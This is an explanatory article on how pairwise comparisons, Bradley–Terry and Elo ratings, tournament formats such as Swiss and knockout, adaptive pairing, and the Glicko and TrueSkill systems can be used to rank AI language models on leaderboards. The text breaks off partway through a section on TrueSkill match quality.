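# Tournament Pairing and Skill Matchmaking as Methods for Comparing AI Models

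## Pairwise comparisons, ratings and what an evaluation is trying to find out

A pairwise comparison is one trial in which a person or a program judges which of two things is better. Chess federations rank players from trials of this kind. Since 2023, much of the public ranking of AI language models has also come from such trials, in which somebody types a prompt, two models answer, and somebody picks the better answer. *On Tournament Design* (Fried, 2024) traces the formal theory of tournaments to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who asked in 1927 how people rank objects by weight or beauty when they can examine only two at a time.

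The main practical difficulty is the number of judgments needed. Twenty models make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. If the better model always won, a good sorting algorithm could rank them in far fewer than 190 trials. But games are noisy, as Fried stresses. The better side sometimes loses, and the same two sides can meet twice with different results, so each pair needs many judgments. *Command A* (2025) reports that when the company Cohere had people compare its model with a competitor, a single evaluation took 800 samples and about 65 annotators. At that rate, a round robin of twenty models, in which every model meets every other, would take 152,000 judgments. The list of models also keeps growing, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records new entries on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026.

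The evaluator can pay for some of these comparisons and has to decide which. A procedure for deciding is a pairing rule.

### Why compare at all, and who does it

Scoring models individually would require only twenty sets of scores for twenty models, but a 4 out of 5 means different things to different people, and to the same person on different days. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) describes a well-known image-quality dataset whose makers collected scores in seven sessions, found that each session had its own scale, and had to run eight further experiments to align the scales. The problem is worse on a website open to everyone. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public site where some 90,000 users had voted by January 2024. The site's creators chose comparisons because they saw no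 way to make so many people follow one grading rubric.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen art experts judge 150 Chinese paintings twice, once by scoring them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing them in pairs. The experts agreed with one another more when comparing than when scoring, at 0.795 against 0.697 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Scores also drift as raters become harder to please. Chatbot Arena asks people to compare two models, but it also lets them vote "both are bad", which is an absolute verdict. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the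 decisive votes did not change, so people still agreed as much as before about which model was better.

A vote for A over B does not show whether A is any good, and Zhao and colleagues needed the experts' scores to put their ranking back on a meaningful scale. The advantage of comparison over scoring is also less secure when a machine does the judging. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues added irrelevant but attractive features to weaker answers, which flipped about 35% of the pairwise verdicts and only 9% of the absolute scores. By contrast, *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that two machine judges agreed on the direction of preference 87.7% of the time when they compared answers directly and 74.6% of the time when they scored them separately. Both results can be right, because agreement on ordinary answers is a different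 property from resistance to manipulated ones. A side-by-side view probably makes any difference between two answers more noticeable, even an irrelevant one.

Some judges are ordinary users. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Other judges are paid. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups at £9 an hour. Recruiting by demographic group gives some control over whose preferences go into the ranking.

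An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates answers in place of a person. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one, which are to show it two answers and ask for the better, to show it one and ask for a grade, or to supply a reference solution as well. The best judge in the paper, GPT-4, agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But when two very similar answers were swapped in order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model in 24%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and to count a win only if both verdicts match. LLM judges also tend to favour longer answers and answers from their own model family, and *PromptOps* (2026) notes that picking a more capable judge does not remove such biases. Human voters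 can be influenced by position too. In May 2026 Arena found that voters in one of its new formats leaned towards the answer on the left, and it added a correction.

### From votes to ratings

Thurstone's model turns votes into numbers by assuming that each item has a true quality, which judges perceive imperfectly. A judge's perception of an item is a random draw from a normal distribution centered on its true quality. The judge picks the item with the higher draw, so the chance of picking one item over another depends only on the difference between their true qualities.

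The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952, with a logistic curve where Thurstone had the normal one. (The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the same model in 1929.) Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk regard the choice between the two as a matter of taste. In the Bradley–Terry model each competitor *i* has a rating θ, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

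Only the difference enters the formula, so adding the same amount to everyone's rating changes nothing. Evaluators are therefore free to pick convenient units, and most borrow those of chess. Multiplying θ by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and adding a constant such as 1500 gives the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the chess system. On that scale the formula reads

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

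where *E* is the expected score, with a win worth 1 and a loss 0. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points gives 10 to the power −0.25, which is 0.562, and 1/1.562 = 0.64. So a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and should still lose more than one comparison in three. Leaderboard gaps are often much smaller than 100 points.

The formula also predicts win rates for pairs that nobody has compared, and an evaluator who skips pairs relies on these predictions. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200, and A's predicted win rate against C is 76%.

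### Why leaderboards gave up the Elo update

Elo's system includes a way of revising ratings after each game:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

Here *S* is the actual score and *K* sets the step size. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives conventional *K* values of 16 for experienced chess players and 32 for novices. If A is rated 1600, B is rated 1500 and *K* is 32, A's expected score is 0.64. If A wins, A gains 32 × 0.36 = 11.5 points and B loses as many, which leaves A at 1611.5 and B at 1488.5. If B wins, B gains 20.5 points and A loses as many, which leaves A at 1579.5 and B at 1520.5. The upset moves more points because it was less expected. If A wins 64% of the time, the gains and losses cancel on average.

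But the order of results affects the ratings. If models A and B both start at 1500 and each wins once, the one that won last finishes three points ahead. If A wins first, it rises to 1516, then drops 17.5 points because it lost as the slight favourite, and finishes at 1498.5. If A wins second, it finishes at 1501.5.

A three-point difference is negligible, but the effect of ordering grows when models are close and K is large. Boubdir and colleagues generated 1,000 results between two simulated models and shuffled their order. When the true win rate was 60%, the ratings from a single ordering were stable. When it was near 50%, the ratings crossed repeatedly and could end with the wrong model ahead. Averaging over at least 100 shuffles mostly fixed the problem.

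LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023 with an Elo table of nine models based on 4,700 votes. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) post listed three requirements for a ranking system. It should work when there are too many models to compare every pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and produce a single order. The Elo ratings proved unstable, and for a while the team ran the update over 1,000 random reorderings of the votes and used the resulting scores. In December 2023 it switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, as described in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update on new models and the Elo system.

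A joint fit looks for the set of ratings under which the whole record of results is most probable, that is, the ratings that maximise

$$\sum_{\text{games}} \log P(\text{winner beats loser})$$

with a tie counting as half a win for each side. At the maximum, every model's expected number of wins, added up over the opponents it actually met, equals the number it actually won. The order of the games appears nowhere.

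LMSYS switched because AI models differ from chess players. A chess federation wants recent games to count for more, because players improve, and it needs a rule that organisers anywhere can apply to one game at a time. An AI leaderboard has every result in one file, and most of its competitors do not change. The switch hardly changed the ranking, but it improved the error bars, which had been too wide. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe the game-by-game score's failure to converge as both a benefit and a drawback, because the score can track changing skill but keeps fluctuating when skill is constant. Fitting all the results jointly is now standard, and LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, has released code for its leaderboards that does this. People still call the results "Elo scores", although they use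 Elo's scale and not its method.

### Four things an evaluator might want

It is tempting to start collecting votes and decide later what they are for. That wastes votes, because different aims call for different pairs.

A firm choosing a model to deploy wants the single best one, so a vote between the fifteenth and sixteenth models hardly helps it choose. Petrova and colleagues put a 95.6% probability on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro being the best of the 28 models they tested, while many lower-ranked models remained statistically indistinguishable. A firm that only wanted the winner could have stopped testing at that point.

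A public leaderboard ranks every model, so it needs votes at every level, and more of them where neighbouring models are closely matched. It does not need votes on every pair. Zhao and colleagues studied three categories of paintings, each with 50 works and therefore 1,225 pairs. In a subsampling test, 612 of those pairs gave a ranking that correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them.

An evaluation may also try to find the win rate of a particular pair. Somebody about to replace model A with model B wants to know how often users will prefer B, and a rating only gives a prediction of that number. Chiang and colleagues treat the table of all pairwise win rates as a separate target and estimate it without the Bradley–Terry assumption. This approach works only if every pair has some chance of being drawn, and for twenty models it requires 190 separate estimates. Cohere's design uses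 one fixed competitor as the anchor, so it fills in only one row of the table, which may be enough for a company that cares about one rival.

Developers also use pairwise comparisons to train reward models, which does not require ranking language models. A reward model is a program fit to recorded human choices so that it can score new responses, and developers then use those scores to train a language model. The comparisons are between individual responses to a prompt. A pair is worth collecting if the choice helps the reward model predict what people like, even when the same language model wrote both responses.

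### The comparison graph

Whatever the aim, ratings require the schedule, the record of which models were compared with each other, to form a connected comparison graph. This graph has a point for each model and a link between any two that have been compared, and it is connected if a path of links joins every pair of models. Suppose twenty models are split into two groups of ten and compared only within their own group. Adding 500 points to every rating in one group would not change the prediction for any observed pair, so more votes within the groups cannot show which group is stronger. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise warns that ratings from separate arenas cannot simply be subtracted from one another.

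Nineteen links are enough to join twenty models, for instance in a chain, but a chain would be a poor design. With 100 votes per link and closely matched neighbours, each gap has a standard error of about 35 Elo points, and the error grows to about 150 between the two ends of the chain. Extra links reduce this error by shortening the paths between models.

Even when comparisons link all the competitors, finite ratings may not exist, because the direction of the wins matters too. If a new model wins all of its first 30 comparisons, raising its rating always improves the fit, so no finite rating is the best one. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) gives the exact condition for finite ratings: however the competitors are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. A lopsided pair is therefore harmless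 if results elsewhere satisfy this condition. In an example from Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, image 3 beats image 1 by 30 to 0, which alone implies an infinite gap. But image 1 won 3 of 30 votes against image 2, and image 2 won 7 of 30 against image 3, so a joint fit gives finite values for all three.

Many evaluators add a small penalty on extreme ratings, which ensures that the software always returns an answer. This is reasonable for a new model that has won every comparison so far. It is misleading when no comparisons connect two groups of models, because the penalty alone then determines the gap between the groups, yet the table looks as reliable as any other.

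### Two assumptions

All of this makes the strong assumption that one number per model is enough. That rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also means that the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C together determine the gap between A and C. Finally, it treats the judges as interchangeable. In Petrova and colleagues' data, Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. A single rating for the model averages over such differences, so it depends on who voted.

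The joint fit also assumes that a model's strength stays constant while votes come in. That is a fairly safe assumption for a model with published weights, but a company can alter a model without changing its name. LMSYS ran into this problem as soon as it switched to the joint fit, because it had been pooling votes for the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. When it rated them separately, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the March version. People may have preferred the March version, but it had left the site in the summer, so the voters might have changed since then, and it had never been paired with the models that arrived later. LMSYS therefore put it back online and paired it directly with the June version.

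## How chess and sports tournaments choose pairings

Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024), in *Tournament design*, judge tournament formats by three standards: how well the final ranking matches the true order of strength, whether the rules treat competitors equally, and whether the event is exciting to watch. Evaluators of AI models care mainly about the first standard, but many tournament rules exist to meet the other two.

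### Round robins, knockouts and groups

In a round robin, every competitor plays every other once, which takes 28 games for eight competitors and 496 for 32. Since everyone faces the same field, there is no need to correct for easy or hard opponents, and counting wins gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit. The drawback is that many of the games are predictable. If the best and worst entrants are 400 Elo points apart, the favourite wins ten times in eleven, and one more such win adds little information about their relative strength. Many games also come too late to affect the title. Devriesere and colleagues cite a study of the 2004–05 English Premier League season, in which 52% of the games after the halfway point had no bearing on who became champion.

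A knockout goes to the other extreme by eliminating the loser of each game. Eight competitors need only seven games to produce a champion, but the organiser learns little about anyone else. Even if the stronger competitor wins every game, the second-best of eight has a three-in-seven chance of going out before the final, because a random draw may put it in the same half as the best. A double knockout, which eliminates competitors after their second loss, reduces this problem but needs about twice as many games.

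Organisers also use seeding, which places entrants by earlier results so that the strongest do not meet early. The standard bracket for eight puts seeds 1, 8, 4 and 5 in one half and 2, 7, 3 and 6 in the other, so the top two can meet only in the final. Even correct seeding can give a weaker entrant an easier path. If the top seed reaches the semi-final, it always faces the fourth or fifth seed there, while the second seed may face the sixth instead of the third. Devriesere and colleagues describe a model in which the second-strongest player therefore reaches the final more often than the strongest. Similarly, in American college basketball, the 10th and 11th seeds tend to go further than the 8th and 9th, who almost certainly meet a first seed in their second game.

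Many events, such as the football World Cup, combine round-robin groups with a knockout. With 32 teams in eight groups of four, the group stage takes 48 games, and the best two teams from each group enter a knockout of 15 more. A team can have one bad game in the group stage and still advance. But when the group stage ends, the comparison graph has eight disconnected parts, so a handful of knockout games provides all the evidence about how the groups compare. A final knockout can also give the title to a team with a worse record. In a simulation of the Czech ice hockey league, adding a playoff to the double round robin cut the strongest team's chance of becoming champion from 48% to 39%.

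### A Swiss tournament by hand

Julius Müller, a Swiss teacher, devised the Swiss system for a chess event in Zürich in 1895. Players stay in the tournament even if they lose. Under the basic rules of FIDE, the international chess federation, the organiser announces the number of rounds beforehand, never pairs the same two players twice, and generally pairs players who have the same score. In the most common version, the Dutch system, the organiser ranks the players on each score by rating and pairs the top half with the bottom half.

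Suppose eight competitors, labelled A to H from highest to lowest rating before the event, play three rounds. They all start on zero points, so they form a single score group, and the first-round pairings are A–E, B–F, C–G and D–H. The four favourites win. In round two, the winners form one group, paired A–C and B–D, and the losers form another, paired E–G and F–H. A, B and E win as expected, but H beats F.

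A and B now have two points each and meet in round three. F and G have none and also meet. C, D, E and H have one point each, and the top-half rule would pair C with E and D with H. But D and H have already played, so the organiser pairs C with H and D with E instead. A beats B, D beats E, F beats G, and H beats C.

| Competitor | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Points | Buchholz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
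| A | beat E | beat C | beat B | 3 | 4 |
| B | beat F | beat D | lost to A | 2 | 6 |
| D | beat H | lost to B | beat E | 2 | 5 |
| H | lost to D | beat F | beat C | 2 | 4 |
| C | beat G | lost to A | lost to H | 1 | 5 |
| E | lost to A | beat G | lost to D | 1 | 5 |
| F | lost to B | lost to H | beat G | 1 | 4 |
| G | lost to C | lost to E | lost to F | 0 | 3 |

The last column shows the Buchholz score, which is used to break ties. It is the sum of the points scored by a competitor's opponents, so it favours competitors who faced stronger opponents. B, D and H all have two points, but B's opponents scored 1, 2 and 3, which puts B ahead. C and E remain level, so the organiser must use another tie-break or draw lots.

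Seven of these twelve games would also be played in a knockout: the four in round one, A–C and B–D in round two, and A–B in round three. The other five are between competitors whom a knockout would already have eliminated. They include both of H's wins, without which H would look like the weakest entrant. The organiser therefore learns something about everyone from 12 games, where a round robin needs 28. The ranking in the middle of the table is still imprecise, since B and H finished level and never played each other.

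Buchholz is also a crude adjustment for opponents' strength, because it matters only when points are equal. At the 2011 European Team Chess Championship, Serbia finished above France with 10 points to 9, although France had the higher Buchholz score, 179 to 152. Devriesere and colleagues consider that order debatable. An evaluator needs neither number, because a joint Bradley–Terry fit weighs each win by the opponent's strength from the start. After only three rounds, however, the fit would need the small penalty on extreme ratings, because A has never lost and G has never won.

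Pairings within a score group also affect how accurate the final ranking is. Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner (2021), in *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments*, simulated 100,000 tournaments of 32 players and seven rounds. They compared three systems, which were the Dutch system, the Burstein system, which pairs the highest-rated player in a group with the lowest, and the Monrad system, which pairs players next to each other in rating. Burstein gave the most accurate final order and Monrad by far the least accurate. They attribute this to upsets, which are more common in close games and move both players the wrong way in a ranking based on points. This explanation may not hold for ratings that take the opponent into account.

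The first round of a Swiss event is often the least useful, since it mostly confirms that the favourites are better. The McMahon system, now the usual format for Go tournaments, gives players starting points based on their ratings. Everyone above a set rating, called the bar, starts with the same top score, so none of the plausible winners starts behind another. If A to D had begun with one point and E to H with none, round one would have been A–C, B–D, E–G and F–H, which is round two of the Swiss event, and the organiser would have saved four games. The risk is that an underrated entrant like H starts a point behind and has to make it up. Online games rely even more heavily on estimated skill, using systems such as Microsoft's TrueSkill.

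### Which format gives the most accurate ranking

*The efficacy of tournament designs* (Sziklai, Biró and Csató, 2022) is the most direct test of which of these formats best recovers the true order of 32 players for a given number of matches. The study fixed the true order, simulated each format a million times, and compared the final rankings with that order.

| Format | Matches |
|---|---|
| Knockout, with losers playing on for the lower places | 80 |
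| Eight groups of four, then knockouts | 112 |
| Draw and process: two knockouts with different draws, combined | 160 |
| Four groups of eight, then knockouts | 176 |
| Two successive group stages, then knockouts | 208 |
| Triple knockout: three games in every pairing | 240 |
| Round robin | 496 |
| Double round robin | 992 |
| Swiss, 5 to 14 rounds | 16 per round |

The results depend on how often the better player wins, so the study used six assumptions about this. In three of them, the better player's chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by 1, 5 or 10 percentage points for each place between the two players in the true ranking. At 1 point per place, the best player beats the second-best 51% of the time and the worst 81% of the time. At 10 points, the best player beats the second-best 60% of the time and never loses to anyone ranked sixth or lower. The other three assumptions use Elo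 ratings from real tournaments: the 2017 Chess World Cup, the 2017–18 Champions League in football and the 2017 Monte-Carlo tennis tournament.

They measured accuracy by counting inversions, the pairs in which a weaker player finishes above a stronger one. They also used a weighted count that gave more weight to mistakes near the top, and two measures based on the true ranks of the winner and of the top eight finishers.

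Playing the same pairs again was a poor use of matches. The triple knockout needs three times as many matches as the simple one, but it never reduced inversions by as much as 8%. Draw and process produced fewer inversions than the triple knockout under every assumption, with 160 matches instead of 240. Each player in the triple knockout plays 15 games against only five opponents, compared with 15 opponents in a 15-round Swiss event. A second round robin did reduce inversions, by about 15% for the chess field and 40% under the steepest assumption, but it requires another 496 matches.

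The Swiss system beat every group format of the same length. Against the knockout, both at 80 matches, it produced fewer inversions in these shares of tournaments:

| Assumption | Swiss more accurate than knockout |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point per place | 63.5% |
| 5 percentage points per place | 90.4% |
| 10 percentage points per place | 93.8% |
| Chess ratings | 56.0% |
| Football ratings | 66.8% |
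| Tennis ratings | 71.0% |

The Swiss system's lead is small for the chess players, who are close in strength, as leading AI models often are. The lead also shrinks when the goal is only to pick the best player, which the knockout and draw-and-process formats did about as well as a Swiss event of the same length.

Seeding improved the other formats by up to 10% when the simulated organiser knew the players' true order. Real organisers do not know it, so Sziklai and colleagues also tested seeding with realistic errors. They set the size of the errors by measuring how far players' results differed from their pre-tournament ratings in 900 performances from six chess tournaments. With these errors, the gain fell to at most 3%. Seeding made the draw and process format worse, probably because its second bracket already spreads the players out and seeding interferes with that.

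The study leaves out draws and changes in strength, and it assumes that the better player is always the favourite, so cycles cannot occur. It also ranks Swiss players by points and Buchholz, and fitting one model to all the results together might rank them more accurately from the same games. Two earlier studies that Devriesere and colleagues cite rated the Swiss system as rather weak, but they looked at fields of only 8 or 16 players. Almost every study uses its own statistical model, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. There is much stronger evidence that the single knockout is weak, since it came last in 11 of the 15 studies the review compared.

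### Choosing each game for its information

All these formats fix the pairing rule in advance and produce informative games only indirectly. An organiser could instead calculate, before each game, which pairing would give the most information. *Selection by pairwise comparisons with limited resources* (Laureti, Mathiesen and Zhang) calculates how much this saves when the aim is to find the single best of *N* items.

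The baseline method runs a series of round robins and drops the weakest items after each one. Telling two items apart takes roughly 1/ε² games, where ε is the difference between their chances of winning. If one item wins 55% of the games and the other wins 45%, ε is 0.1 and it takes about 100 games. As weak items drop out, the remaining ones are closer in strength, so ε shrinks and each further elimination takes more games. The total number of comparisons grows in proportion to *N*² log *N*.

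Their alternative, which they call min-ent, keeps a running probability ψ for each item that it is the best. The uncertainty that remains is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k \psi_k \log_2 \psi_k$$

which is 3 bits when eight items are equally likely to be the best and 0 when one of them is certain. Before each game, the program goes through every possible pair, weighs the two outcomes by their probability, and estimates how far the result would lower *H*. It then plays the pair with the largest expected drop.

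Laureti and colleagues tested this on an especially hard case, in which one item beats each of the others 60% of the time and all the others are equal. They counted the games needed to identify the best item with a probability of 0.6. With min-ent, the number grew roughly in proportion to the number of items, *N*. With repeated round robins, it grew as *N* to the power 1.5. Doubling the number of items therefore roughly doubles the games needed with min-ent and multiplies the games needed with round robins by about 2.8. When the best item won only 55% of its games, the exponents were 0.82 for min-ent and 1.25 for round robins.

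These savings depend on information that an evaluator rarely has. Min-ent requires advance information about how quality is distributed and how it translates into win probabilities, and in the test the program was given the fact that the best item would win 60% of the time. The paper leaves open how well the method works when that information is wrong. As the test went on, the share of games that involved the best item approached 100%, which suits a company choosing one model but would leave the rest of a leaderboard unmeasured.

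A cruder method called ran-fil is meant for cases with no prior knowledge. It pairs the items at random, replaces each loser with a copy of the winner, reshuffles, and repeats. It occasionally brings back an eliminated item, in case the best one lost early by bad luck. At the end, it picks the item with the most wins. Ran-fil was less efficient than min-ent but clearly better than round robins.

Mark Glickman and Shane Jensen proposed a similar method for chess. *Swiss-system chess tournaments and unfairness* (Csató and Krumer, 2024) summarises it. The method chooses the pairings expected to change the estimates of the players' strengths the most. It pairs players of similar strength as soon as it can, whereas a Swiss event does so only in the later rounds. With 50 players and 16 rounds, it ranked the players better than a version of the Swiss system. Csató and Krumer know of no Swiss chess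 tournament with more than 11 rounds, so chess has had little use for the method, but AI evaluations are not limited to so few rounds.

### Rules an evaluator can drop

Fried points out that a tournament designer has to worry about hurting players' feelings and entertaining an audience, while someone sorting objects does not. AI models are closer to objects in these respects, so an evaluator can ignore many of the pairing rules used in chess.

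White moves first in chess and has an advantage, so FIDE limits the difference between a player's number of White and Black games. With an odd number of rounds, some imbalance is inevitable. Csató and Krumer examined 28 elite Swiss events and found that players with one more White game than Black scored about 0.35 points more than comparable players with one fewer. In the four events with 11 rounds, the gap was 0.57 points, more than a draw is worth. This is seriously unfair to the players but hardly affects the accuracy of the overall ranking. When Führlich and colleagues forced every player to alternate colours, the final order was about as accurate as before. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the order of the two answers. An evaluator can use both orders for every pair, so the choice of pairs need not take order into account.

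Suspense matters even less when comparing AI models. Csató and Sziklai (2026), in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system*, simulated team chess events and found that extra rounds make the ranking more accurate but make it more likely that a team has won before the last round. In a field of 16 teams with one clear favourite, raising the favourite's chance of winning from 67% to 71% raised the chance of a meaningless last round from 3.3% to more than 5.6%. When a chess event is decided early, spectators get bored and the leader may ease off. A language model does not ease off when it leads, and an evaluator who finds the winner early can save the remaining budget.

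Some tournament rules reward competitors. In the 2023 West Coast Conference women's basketball tournament, Gonzaga and Portland needed only two wins for the title because of their regular-season results, while four other teams needed five. FIDE normally gives a player left without an opponent the same points as for a win. An evaluator of AI models should never record such a win, because no comparison took place. Fairness also doesn't require every model to have the same number of comparisons, since a new model may need hundreds while an old one at the bottom of the ranking needs none.

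Chess bans repeat pairings so firmly that FIDE's *GENERAL HANDLING RULES FOR SWISS TOURNAMENTS* list an accidental repeat among the few grounds for changing pairings after publication. For single votes between AI models, the ban makes no sense. A model with a 100-point lead loses 36% of votes, so one vote shows very little. If the same two models meet on 100 different prompts, the stronger one fails to win a majority only about once in 400 times. The evaluator can thus make a pairing as reliable as the budget allows, which no chess organiser can do. The prompts have to be different because repeating a question mostly produces similar answers. The warning from Sziklai and colleagues about repeating pairs still applies to the budget as a whole, since votes used on one pair are not available for others.

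When each pair of models gets many votes, the evaluator should keep all the votes, not just the majority result. Recording only majorities would treat 51 votes to 49 the same as 90 to 10. The Chess Olympiad, where teams play on four boards, used to rank teams by the points from all their boards. Since 2008 it has ranked them by matches won, which likewise counts a narrow win as much as a large one. Csató and Sziklai found that the old rule gave a better trade-off between accuracy and suspense.

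Schedules for human players also have to allow for rest and slow games. World Rugby recommends at least four clear days between matches, and a Swiss round cannot begin until the slowest game of the previous round has finished. Models do not need rest, and one model can answer thousands of prompts at once against twenty different opponents. Developers already run tournaments among a model's own outputs, and *ArenaRL* (2026) tries knockout, double-elimination and Swiss versions. Judges are the scarce resource, because they cost money and human judges get tired. The one good reason to keep rounds is that adaptive pairing uses earlier results to choose later pairs. An evaluator who sends out 10,000 comparisons at once gets the answers sooner but has to choose all the pairs before seeing any votes.

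## How rating systems and online games match players

An online game has no rounds or fixed list of entrants, so when a player asks for a match, the matchmaking software has to pick an opponent from whoever is waiting. It therefore needs a usable skill estimate for every player, including those who have played only twice or have been away for a year. Elo ratings are bad at this because a 1500 after three games looks the same as a 1500 after three hundred. Glickman (2000) called this Elo's fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*.

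### Glicko and the rating deviation

Mark Glickman had already designed a replacement in the mid-1990s. In his Glicko system, each player has a rating *r* and a rating deviation *RD*, which is roughly the standard error of the rating. A player rated 1500 with an RD of 50 probably belongs somewhere between 1400 and 1600. With an RD of 350, the usual value for a newcomer, the range is 800 to 2200. After a game against opponent *j*, the two numbers change as follows:

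$$\frac{1}{RD'^2} = \frac{1}{RD^2} + q^2 g_j^2 E(1-E), \qquad r' = r + q\,RD'^2\, g_j\,(s - E)$$

Here *s* is the actual score, *q* is ln 10/400, or about 0.00576, and *g* is a discount for opponents whose own ratings are uncertain:

$$g_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3q^2 RD_j^2/\pi^2}}$$

The discount factor *g* is 0.99 for an opponent with a rating deviation (RD) of 50 and 0.67 for one with an RD of 350. *E* is the Elo expected score, except that the rating gap is also multiplied by *g*.

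Suppose a newcomer with an RD of 350 beats an established player with an RD of 50, and both are rated 1500. The newcomer's rating rises to 1675 and their RD falls to 248. The established player's rating drops by less than five points. An Elo update with *K* at 32 would have moved both ratings by 16 points.

The same bad result therefore lowers some players' ratings far more than others'. In *Glicko-Boost*, Glickman applies an extended version of the system to a small tournament of eight fictitious players. Two of them start with ratings of 2265 and 2255, and each scores half a point from six games. The one with an RD of 70 loses 54 rating points, and the one with an RD of 200 loses 173.

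A player's rating deviation (RD) falls as they play and rises while they are away. In the original Glicko system, RD grows each month to √(RD² + *c*²), up to a ceiling of 350. If an organiser decides that a player with an RD of 50 should count as a complete unknown after 100 idle months, *c* is 34.6. The player's RD then rises to 61 after one month away and 130 after a year. The rating does not change during the break, but it moves faster in the first games back. Glicko-2, the later version, also raises the uncertainty after a run of results that do not fit the rating, since the player may have improved or declined. The chess site Lichess uses Glicko-2 and starts everyone at 1500 ± 1000.

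A language model with fixed weights does not lose skill while idle, so an evaluator has no reason to increase the uncertainty of its rating during that time. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses Glicko to rate language models that play chess, but in its version the rating deviation (RD), which measures this uncertainty, only falls. New models enter at 1500 with an RD of 350 and appear on the leaderboard once their RD is 100 or less, which takes about 30 games. Under the formula, it would take 12 games if every opponent were evenly matched and had an RD of 50. *ChessArena* also stops RD from falling below 50 so that ratings keep moving, which makes more sense for people than for models that never change. Glicko-2's reaction to surprising results could be more useful to an AI evaluator, as a sign that a company has altered a model.

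Glicko shares a weakness with Elo because it also counts a draw as half a win and half a loss. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that in correspondence chess, where players may consult chess engines, about 95% of games between top players are draws. Weaker players draw far less often. Ratings at the top stagnated, and in 2023 the game's federation adopted a new system in which the chance of a draw depends on the players' strength. AI leaderboards could face the same problem if strong models tie on most easy prompts.

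### TrueSkill

Microsoft built TrueSkill for Xbox Live, its console gaming service, where a match might involve eight separate players or two teams of four. *TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel) applies Thurstone's model to games, so a player's performance varies around their skill with a spread of β. It also treats the skill itself as uncertain, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Newcomers start with μ at 25 and σ at 25/3, or 8.33, and β is half the starting σ, or 4.17.

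Xbox Live leaderboards list players by μ − 3σ, a level their true skill almost certainly exceeds. A newcomer starts at 0. In an example from Microsoft Research, a player with a mean of 30 and a σ of 5 scores 15 and ranks below a friend with a mean of 28 and a σ of 2, who scores 22. An AI leaderboard could use the same rule to keep a model with a few lucky votes off the top, but it would also rank new models low just because they are new.

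TrueSkill adds a little uncertainty before every game, whereas Glicko adds it for every month. As a result, a player's TrueSkill rank can drop after a win. One player of a racing game complained of dropping about 50 places after beating three lower-ranked opponents. Microsoft Research explained that σ rises slightly before each race and an expected win does not bring it back down, so μ − 3σ can fall.

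Tracking uncertainty makes it easier to find even matches. Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on thousands of results from a trial version of the shooter Halo 2. In one-on-one games it predicted the winner only slightly better than Elo, with 32.4% errors against 33.2%. They then took the fifth of the games that each system rated most even and had the other system predict the winners. Elo got 40.6% of TrueSkill's selection wrong, while TrueSkill got only 30.8% of Elo's wrong. Many games that looked even on Elo ratings were therefore fairly predictable.

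The number of games needed to estimate a player's skill depends on the format. Microsoft Research gives a minimum of 12 for one-against-one games, 3 when eight players compete separately, and 91 for two teams of eight, and says the real figure can be up to three times higher. The finishing order of eight players provides much more information than a single win, while a team result provides little information about any one member. An AI evaluator could also ask a judge to rank several answers at once, though reading eight answers takes much longer than reading two.

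*TrueSkill 2* (2018) describes a successor to TrueSkill that uses a player's experience, kills, tendency to quit, skill in other game modes and squad membership as well as the match result. It correctly predicted 68% of outcomes in past Halo 5 matches, compared with 52% for the original. Halo Infinite, a later game in the series, started everyone afresh, and according to Halo Waypoint, in-game performance quickly reveals a new player's skill.

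But Microsoft Research had earlier defended rating players on results alone, arguing that players chase any statistic that counts towards their rating, even at their team's expense. An evaluator who sets a new model's starting rating from its benchmark scores faces a smaller risk of this kind, because votes soon outweigh the starting value.

### A fair game is not always an informative one

TrueSkill scores a possible match by the chance of a draw, relative to the chance for two players whose skills are known to be equal:

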